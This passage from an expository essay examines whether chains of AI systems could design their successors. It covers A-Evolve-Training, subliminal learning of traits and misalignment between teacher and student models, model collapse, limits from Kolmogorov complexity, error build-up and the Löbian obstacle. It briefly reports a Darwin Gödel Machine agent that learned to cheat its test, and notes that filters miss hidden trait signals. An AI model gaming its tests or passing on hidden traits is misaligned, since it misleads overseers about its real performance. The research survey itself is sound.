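5. A meta agent rewrote the instructions for the next round. These included a recommended recipe and a growing list of ideas to avoid. The meta agent couldn't change the basic rules that people had given it.

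The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026. This is a strong result for automated post-training, but the system had used the leaderboard to choose its next experiments, so the score wasn't a fully independent test. Human competitors could consult the same leaderboard, so comparing the system with them is fairer than relying on its score alone.

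The system also detected that its internal test had become misleading. Some changes raised the overall internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94 and the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The meta agent then requested changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score, such as using less data from overrepresented puzzle types.

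Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery because the system changed what counted as evidence. The response was certainly more intelligent than pursuing the internal score. But their rules already told the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the leaderboard and internal scores. So although the system found that its own test had failed and decided what to do next, it used a standard that people had supplied.

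### How recursive A-Evolve-Training is

A-Evolve-Training doesn't produce a chain of models that design their successors. The trained model solved puzzles and took no part in designing the next one. Every round started from the same Nemotron model, even if an earlier round had produced a better version. Only the instructions for the search carried over from one round to the next.

This arrangement makes the experiment unusually close to a swap test, because the starting model and the number of agents stayed the same while the instructions changed. The leaderboard score rose in each round, so later instructions led to better models from the same starting point. But those instructions included the best recipe found so far, and an agent that copies a good recipe will produce a good model without being any better at finding new ones. To test whether the later instructions also make agents better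 at finding recipes, researchers could remove the earlier recipes from the final instructions, use a new set of puzzles and compare the results with those from the original instructions.

Shi and colleagues had first tried a more cumulative design, in which specialised agents handled data, training and evaluation, and built on each other's intermediate results. It failed, and they attribute this partly to unnoticed variations that accumulated along with the intended changes. Returning to the same workspace each round made the results comparable again. This is a problem for the layered argument, because the working system succeeded by not letting each round build on the previous round's models and code.

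The same system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues had no human result to compare these with, so they claim only that the process could run at that scale. They also decline to call the 30-billion-parameter result the first time an autonomous system matched human researchers.

### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for progress towards "the last AI built by humans", meaning a system that could create its own successors. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they make "meta-improvements" to their method of improving.

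By that description, the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in the middle. Its agents diagnosed their own failures and chose what to change, but people determined how the wider search worked. A-Evolve-Training is slightly higher in one respect because it revised its search instructions, though it did so under fixed rules and for a separate model. The design in *Hyperagents* comes closest to the top because the part that proposes changes can rewrite itself. MetaAI-Mini would resemble a simpler Darwin Gödel Machine if someone ran it. These positions are approximate, and none of the systems comes near the highest level, at which a system would take over the development of new generations of models.

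A higher position on the scale means that a system does more of the work itself. It doesn't mean that the system does the work well, or that successive rounds improve faster. The experiments with published scores compare as follows:

| System | What changed | Rounds | Did later rounds improve faster? | Where the gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | 80 | The comparison with a fixed improver can't settle this | The run stopped with the best agent at 50% on SWE-bench |
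| *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* | Scaffold | 13 | No sign of it: the first three gains shrank and later ones were irregular | Three rounds produced no change worth keeping |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training recipe and search instructions, with new weights trained from the same base each round | 4 | No swap test, and the recipe carried over between rounds | Scores stayed at 0.84 to 0.85 for a time, then reached 0.86 |

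### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments such as A-Evolve-Training offer a credible route to recursive self-improvement. He told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". Computer systems that improve in response to feedback have existed for decades, in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He considers it much harder to build a system that can do the research needed for a more powerful successor without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. He says such a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings.

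Bentley is right that repeated improvement is an old idea and that the new experiments still depend heavily on people. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't train a better language model, and people supplied A-Evolve-Training's starting model, basic rules and chips. But his requirements are too strict as a definition. A program that got better at rewriting itself would be recursive even if its hardware never changed, although that hardware might soon limit it. His objection is more convincing against the claim that these systems could sustain their own development.

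*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises a similar objection, comparing self-improving AI with attempts to create self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists have made substantial progress on particular components but haven't produced the complete process. The comparison is a useful reminder that working parts don't guarantee a working whole, but it doesn't show how difficult the remaining parts of AI development are.

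John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that experiments in having models train new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, believes that AI companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing Anthropic's reports that its models are doing a growing share of its research. Those reports are evidence of how much work people have handed over, but not of whether the models are producing the ideas for a better successor. Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

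The paper that introduces the five-level scale acknowledges that recursive self-improvement could need enormous investment in computing power, and that people might still have to check whether each round brought a meaningful gain. The process would be pointless if developing and testing a new model cost more than the improvement was worth. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell a more capable system from one that had learned to exploit its tests.

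Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper doesn't provide a practical road map, though it could help developers and policymakers understand the technical problems and risks. She also questioned whether there would ever be a clear moment when AI became independent of human development. If people hand over responsibility gradually, it may be unclear which model was the last one they built.

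## What successors inherit from humans through data and teacher models

The third premise of the layered argument is that each added layer leaves people fewer choices. Even where people no longer make a choice, their influence can reach a successor through its training data and the older models used to train and evaluate it.

### How human influence reaches a successor

Successors inherit from humans most directly through pre-training. A network that learns to predict human text also learns which subjects people wrote about, which explanations they found convincing and which research methods they tried. If someone asks the model for a new architecture, its suggestions start from what it learned from that text.

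Synthetic data, which a model generates, adds a step between people and the successor. Yang's thesis describes reliance on finite human data as one of three ways people limit AI. He shows that a model can generate more pre-training data for itself from a fixed amount of human text, without copying a finished chatbot. This gets more out of the human text, but the model still learned from that text.

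Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, often to make a smaller and cheaper version. The student may learn from text the teacher generated or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The probabilities are much more informative because they also show which other tokens were good alternatives. If a teacher assigns "river" a probability of 0.6 and "stream" 0.3, the generated text includes only the word that was picked.

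AI judges pass on human preferences. Engineers commonly show people two answers, A and B, ask which is better, and train a judge to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A one-point lead means that the judge expects people to choose A about 73% of the time. The judge can then score millions of answers that nobody reads. If the original raters favoured long answers, the judge will too, and so will a successor trained to please it.

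*When AI builds AI* (Lee, 2025), a Fortune commentary by a Goldman Sachs executive, presents synthetic data, distillation and machine-driven reinforcement learning as ways AI already builds AI. These methods transfer work from people to machines, but synthetic data and distillation also pass on what earlier models learned from people.

### Subliminal learning

A student can even inherit traits that don't appear in its training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Their basic experiment has five steps:

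1. Take a base model and turn one copy into a teacher with a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

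The student names owls more often, although the teacher's data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. They also found that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could pass from teacher to student.

The original work mainly used OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated it with models anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and the student was trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. The effect reappeared and was very large for some politicians. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

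Other results were weaker. Sequences of chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did, and the Ministral 8B model showed almost no effect. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic method worked in only one of four models and failed to transmit a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". Overall, the results are good evidence that simple preferences can pass between models, but much weaker evidence that a whole outlook on how to design AI would.

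Filtering doesn't reliably remove the signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. An engineer inspecting the same data would probably find nothing suspicious.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

A toy model with two weights, a and b, that both start at 0 shows how this can happen. Its answer to number questions is a + b, and its owl score, which measures how much it favors owls, is a. The teacher ends up with a = 1 and b = 0, so it answers 1 to number questions and has an owl score of 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is trained to give the same answer. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The student now has an owl score of 0.5, although it was never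 trained on owls.

In a different base model, the liking for owls might be a − b, so the same training on numbers would leave the owl score at 0. This is the intuition behind Cloud and colleagues' theorem that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher moves a student towards it if both started from the same weights. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent in real language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average shift that the instruction to love an animal caused in the teacher's internal numbers, called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's number lists produced a similar shift in the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

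Their account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to the base model didn't change its favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. The vectors were also specific to each model. A vector that helped a model predict its own teacher's numbers was much less useful for predicting another model's.

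### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

A shared base model now seems to help a lot, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small language models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and measured how much those students' preference for it had risen.

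| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The gains between unrelated models are small but too frequent to be chance. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, transfer was more even, and pairs from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, even when the text had nothing to do with animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names in one test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained.

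Researchers also disagree about the role of the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies with that instruction and 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

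Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA causes the effect. When they used the best step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. A student with a rank-1 addition named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained on the same 25,800 examples. But penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer, and so did adding new examples. They suggest that anything that pushes a student towards a simple explanation of the data encourages it to adopt the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so calling the effect an "artifact" seems too strong, although its size clearly depends on how engineers train the student.

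### Biases that the chain adds

A successor may also acquire biases that nobody gave its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 animals, 30 colours and 30 cities. Similar preferences tended to strengthen together in the student model, and a competing preference often strengthened more than the teacher's own. A preference could therefore change as it passed down a chain of models, leaving the final model with a favourite that its designers never chose.

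Distillation can also undo corrections made to the teacher. Engineers sometimes train a model to ignore spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grass in photographs. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight such methods and found that students often relied on these correlations more than their teachers did. The corrections passed on best when teacher and student were of similar size, which is a problem for anyone who distils large models into small ones.

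Each of these experiments stops after one teacher and one student, so none of them shows what happens over many generations. If every student acquired half its teacher's preference, only 3% of the original preference would remain after five generations. But a student that names cats 87% of the time might be almost as effective a teacher as its predecessor.

### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

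Losing human influence can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each model learns from the previous one's output. At first, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

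Rare content is lost mainly through sampling. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that learns only from those sentences will never mention it, and neither will any later model. In the simplest version of this process, with samples of a fixed size, only one kind of sentence eventually remains. A kind that made up 1% of the original data has a 1% chance of being the one that remains.

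A model can also add errors of its own if it is too simple to represent the data or if its training procedure favours the wrong patterns.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 125 million parameters. After fine-tuning on real text, its perplexity was 34, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

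They generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common wording. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, later found that errors grew faster when models stuck more closely to likely words. The search method may therefore have made the decline steeper.

### What happens if the original data stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that most studies of collapse had thrown away the old data at every step. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier generated ones.

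They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let E be the extra error from fitting a model once to noisy data. If new data replaces old, the error after n generations is nE. If data accumulates, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training set, and the error is at most

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.65E. Ten generations of replacement would give an error of 10E, compared with at most 1.55E with accumulation.

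The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave later language models equally large sets of purely generated stories, performance still declined, though more slowly. With accumulated data, models that generated pictures of faces still kept getting slightly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses, so rare cases can fade even when the original data is kept.

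GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so a fixed set of good examples prevented collapse even though people hadn't written them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a model whose own sources are stable.

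Researchers still disagree in 2026, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) examined 28 papers and found at least eight definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that these include error that grows without limit, a loss of variety, and a change in how much a model gains from more data. A model could avoid the first and still show the others. This helps reconcile the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues with a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes that result as showing that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

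The theory also depends on its assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse is arbitrarily fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Keeping the original data is an easy precaution for a chain of AI designers, but if that data is human text, it preserves the human influence that the chain was supposed to remove.

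### How original and varied AI research ideas are

Rare cases matter in research because important new ideas are usually unlikely. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts in language processing to judge proposals without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel, giving them an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for ideas by human researchers. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic were distinct.

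To test whether the ideas worked in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When other experts reviewed the results, the scores of the AI ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas, erasing the AI's earlier lead. Proposals that look original on paper can ignore practical difficulties that an experienced researcher would anticipate. An AI judge trained on first impressions of ideas would therefore have rewarded the wrong ones.

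Real experiments can supply better feedback, which doesn't come from human text. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Zitong Yang and colleagues had a system automatically test a language model's ideas and used the results to guide an evolutionary search. Within ten rounds, the search found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. They also used the results as rewards for reinforcement learning. This raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on a few simple, safe proposals.

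Using several models may not restore the variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions. When asked for a metaphor about time, many compared it to a river. A chain of AI designers from different companies could therefore keep returning to the same ideas, since they would have learned from much of the same writing.

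### Information from outside human text

Self-play is the clearest way around this limit, as AlphaGo Zero showed at Go. In mathematics, a proof checker provides the same kind of external check as the rules of Go. DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) learned by writing formal proofs and training on those that the checker accepted. Together with a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

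Rewarding a model for correct final answers can also make its reasoning less human. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model, this way without first showing it examples of human reasoning. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek then used readable examples to train R1, restoring some of the human influence it had left out of R1-Zero.

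A model can learn different things from each of these sources. It can learn what follows from a set of axioms by using a proof checker, and what follows from the rules of a game through self-play, but it can't learn from either whether a drug is safe. A simulator can train a robot cheaply, but if its programmers got the friction of a wet floor wrong, the robot will learn to walk on a floor unlike the real one. Facts about drug safety and friction still have to come from observation.

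AI research has an advantage here because a training run is an experiment that tests how well an untried architecture learns, which nobody can be sure of from reading the literature. But when architectures are tested on how well they predict human text, the search selects designs that suit that text. People's writing then influences the architecture as well as the weights, even if no person has seen the design.

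### Which human choices fade

Human choices are most likely to fade when they affect few examples or when an outside test contradicts them. For example, a rare turn of phrase can disappear by chance, and a popular but weak opening in Go disappears because it loses. An accidental preference will probably weaken if the next model has a different base model from its teacher, particularly if it learns from the teacher's written output instead of its probabilities.

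Common patterns in human text are much harder to lose, because they appear many times in every generation's training data and keeping the original data renews them. The objective and the evaluator can last even longer. If no layer can change a test, the hundredth successor has to pass the same test as the first. A mistaken assumption in that test can gain influence over time, since each generation has another chance to adapt to it.

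Adding generations of models therefore doesn't by itself dilute human influence. Companies usually start from one base model and have older versions write and grade the training data for successors, which is close to ideal for passing on the traits of earlier models. The test suggested earlier for this premise was to change one human choice and measure the effect on the final model. That test would have to run over many generations to show whether the effect ever fades.

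## Randomness and stability in a chain of designers

The fourth premise of the layered argument is that a layer can be both random enough to find new designs and stable enough for another layer to build on. These requirements conflict because a random change that might improve a design might also damage it, and the next layer would inherit the damage.

### What a chain can produce on its own

Mathematics sets a strict limit on a chain that uses no randomness and receives nothing from outside. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a deterministic designer p writes a successor, which writes another, and so on for n generations. Anyone could describe the last one by giving p, the number n and the instruction "run each program's output as the next program, n times". It follows that

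K(successor) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of that fixed instruction. Writing down n takes very little space. If p needs eight million bits, or one megabyte, its millionth successor needs at most a few dozen more, plus c.

This is a case of a general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where f is any fixed procedure (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a similar proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) gives the same logarithmic limit for a machine that improves itself by searching for proofs.

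A Twitter user called Anton argued that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement*, points out that a better program can have a shorter description. One commenter imagines a program that predicts a ball's path over the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred recorded positions. A program that uses the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity would be shorter and more accurate.

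The bound also ignores running time. Another commenter compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same, because only the number of games differs, but the second plays Go much better. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero's weights, which fill megabytes although the rules and the learning algorithm are short. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the weights from the rules and algorithm, so by this measure the weights contain almost no new information.

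The bound therefore limits how much information a chain can contain, but we can infer little from it about how skilled the chain can become. For example, if someone flips a coin and hides the result, no successor can work out which side is up, however intelligent it is.

### What random draws and test results add

A designer that uses random draws can exceed the bound. A design that records the results of a thousand coin flips will usually need about a thousand more bits to describe. But Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* observes that purposeless changes raise Kolmogorov complexity fastest, because a purposeful change can be described more briefly by its purpose. Scrambling a network's weights, for example, would add a lot of information but ruin the network.

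Most random draws in computing add hardly any information in this sense. They come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 64-bit seed, all the draws together add about 64 bits. The chain still gains variety, because random draws spread its attempts over designs that nobody thought to list.

Variety is useful only if some of it contains a pattern. Finzi and colleagues simulated rows of 64 cells that changed step by step under a simple rule, then trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned all they could. Under another, they learned nothing because the results looked random. Under a third, they kept improving with more training. The rules were about equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so the amount of computation alone doesn't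 determine whether the results are worth learning.

A layer can use test results to separate useful variation from noise. If it generates 100 candidates and uses a test on outside data to pick one, that choice adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. A thousand such choices add less than a kilobyte, which is very little, but all of it is about which designs work. Training on new observations can add far more information.

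Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that without an independent test, nothing steers a chain of designers toward improvement. If a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training makes the two identical. Any difference comes from imperfect training, and there is no reason to expect it to be an improvement. It can also make the successor worse, as in model collapse. They add that models now produce proposals so easily that checking them becomes the bottleneck.

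The share of outside correction can shrink over time. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, each generation removes a fraction α of the remaining error, so after n generations the part left over is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this equals 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it levels off at about 29%. A chain can therefore rely less and less on outside evidence, as long as the share doesn't shrink too quickly.

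### How errors build up

Suppose each layer passes on the intended objective correctly with probability q, and that mistakes in different layers are independent. The objective then survives n layers with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, the results are:

| Layers | No checks | Checks catch half the errors | Checks catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
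| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 78% |

Good checks make a large difference, but they may become less effective as the chain goes on. A check removes only the errors it can detect. If later designers learn from designs that passed, they may make more of the errors it misses. A chain that starts in the right-hand column of the table could then drift towards the middle one.

Yampolskiy compares this build-up to mutations in living things. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and they may accumulate until the software breaks down or evaluates its successors incorrectly. Incorrect evaluation is especially serious because it makes every later generation less reliable.

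The table assumes that each layer receives the objective only from the layer before it. Engineers can instead give every layer the original specification, so that a misreading in the third layer need not reach the fourth. This removes much of the problem but not all of it, because the third layer designs the fourth and may build it to misread the specification in the same way.

### Why the best candidate disappoints

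Even when every layer keeps the right objective, noisy tests can mislead the chain about its progress, because a winning score is partly luck.

Suppose a layer produces 100 candidates whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The test adds random errors with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, then

expected true gain = measured gain × V(true) / [V(true) + V(error)]

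where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so only half of any measured gain is likely to be real. Measured gains have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will appear to gain about 3.55 points. Its expected true gain is about 1.77.

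Testing each candidate four times would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the winner's expected true gain to 2.24 points. Testing 400 candidates once each would take the same 400 tests but raise the gain only to 2.10. In this example, the extra tests are more useful for measuring existing designs than for trying new random ones.

Most random changes to a working program make it worse, so assuming that changes average zero is optimistic. If the average change lowers performance by two points, the winner will appear to gain 1.55 points but will actually lose about 0.23. A chain that accepted such winners would get worse while appearing to improve. The problem also grows as good designs become more alike. If the true gains vary half as much and the test is no more accurate, only a fifth of a measured difference from the average is real.

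Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, saw a small gain disappear when they retested it. In each of two rounds, they trained an image classifier with three learning rates, picked the winner using one set of images, and compared it with the previous version on 25,000 draws from a separate set. The first winner's gain was 11.69 percentage points in the selection test and 11.95 in the second test. The second winner's gain fell from 0.43 points to −0.02, so the system rejected the change because the evidence for it was too weak. This doesn't prove that the change was harmful.

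### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but living things reproduce and evolve. He proposed that machines below a critical size would build simpler machines, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe his design for a machine above the threshold. It has a constructor that can build anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller. It also carries a description of itself. To reproduce, it goes through these steps:

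1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the description.
2. The constructor builds a new machine from one copy, taking parts from the surroundings.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine and its description can include an extra part. A random change to the description of that part produces a new feature that the offspring inherit. A change that damages the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

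This design offers a way to combine randomness with stability. A layer could make random changes to the designs it proposes while protecting the parts that copy the objective and run the tests. The drawback is that the chain couldn't improve the protected parts. It would also have to copy the objective word for word, as von Neumann's copier does.

Von Neumann's idea doesn't contradict the description-length bound. He used "complexity" to mean something like "the potentiality to do things", not the length of a description. Random changes also bring in information from outside.

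His threshold is less useful as a forecast. He never defined it precisely, and he assumed an almost unlimited supply of parts, while a chain of AI designers needs chips and electricity, which cost money. Reproduction is also trivial for an AI model, because its weights are a file that can be copied, but the copy is no better than the original.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that language models have an equivalent threshold, which a model crosses when it can simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults. They judge that current models haven't crossed it. But they have no numerical measure of the threshold, and they acknowledge that crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance.

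### Eigen's error threshold

The German chemist Manfred Eigen studied a related limit in 1971. He asked how long a molecule's genetic sequence could be before copying errors destroyed the information in it. Let u be the chance of an error in each letter, L the number of letters, and s the number of times faster the correct sequence reproduces than its faulty copies. The correct sequence survives in the population if

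s(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

If each letter has a one in 1,000 chance of being miscopied, a sequence of 1,000 letters is copied perfectly about 37% of the time, so it must reproduce at least 2.7 times as fast as its rivals to persist. A sequence of 2,000 letters must reproduce 7.4 times as fast.

Eigen's model suggests that selection can preserve an objective that any single line of designers would eventually lose. If each layer keeps the objective with probability 0.95, a single line of 50 layers will probably lose it. But if each designer produces many successors, correct versions can persist if they leave just over 5% more successors than faulty ones, since 1/0.95 is about 1.053.

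The analogy fails if losing the objective doesn't lower the score. In Eigen's model, faulty molecules reproduce more slowly, but a faulty AI designer might score as well as a correct one, or better if it has learned to cheat, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Then s is 1 or less, and selection either doesn't preserve the objective or removes it.

The chain also has some advantages over molecules. Engineers can store the original objective and compare each layer with it, whereas molecules have no master copy. Errors in a program also don't all matter equally, because the chain needs to preserve what the designs are for but can change nearly everything else.

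### Stability through proof

The surest way to keep a chain stable would be to accept a change only after proving that it helps. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how a program could apply this rule to changes in its own code.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, environment, rewards and costs, and initial code. The proof searcher looks for a new version of the code together with a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward than keeping the current code. Once it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new version can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

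The machine compares each possible change with keeping its current code. If it keeps the code, it will go on searching and may find something better, so it can justify a small improvement today only by proving that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources, so the machine won't get stuck on a design that is only better than similar ones.

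Schmidhuber also describes the Gödel machine's limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. It must also ignore those whose proofs would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers adopt unproven changes all the time because they work in tests. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new architecture will learn chemistry better, and a machine that waited for such a proof might never change its architecture.

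### The Löbian obstacle

A chain that relies on proofs has a further difficulty when a designer must trust its successor's reasoning. Researchers say a property "tiles" if agents that have it will keep it when they modify themselves or build successors. Demski uses this definition in *Seeking Collaborators* and treats tiling as part of a broader question about when one intelligence can trust another.

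Suppose a designer wants a successor that acts only after proving that an action is safe. Both use the same formal system. Before building the successor, the designer wants to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. That would require proving that the system's own conclusions about safety are true.

Löb's theorem prevents this, because such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If the designer could prove it for every claim about safety, it could also prove every such claim, including the false ones. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, calls the resulting inability to trust successors the Löbian obstacle.

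The designer could build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one reliable. But if every designer did this, the ability to reason would shrink with each generation, when recursive design is meant to increase it. The designer could instead check each proof as the successor produces it, which doesn't require trusting the successor in general. However, the designer would then have to stay involved in every decision.

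*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that in 2013, Stuart Armstrong found a way around the obstacle from Löb's theorem by noting that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches some basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. So the theorem rules out one form of certainty about successors, but not well-founded confidence in them.

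### Stability through testing

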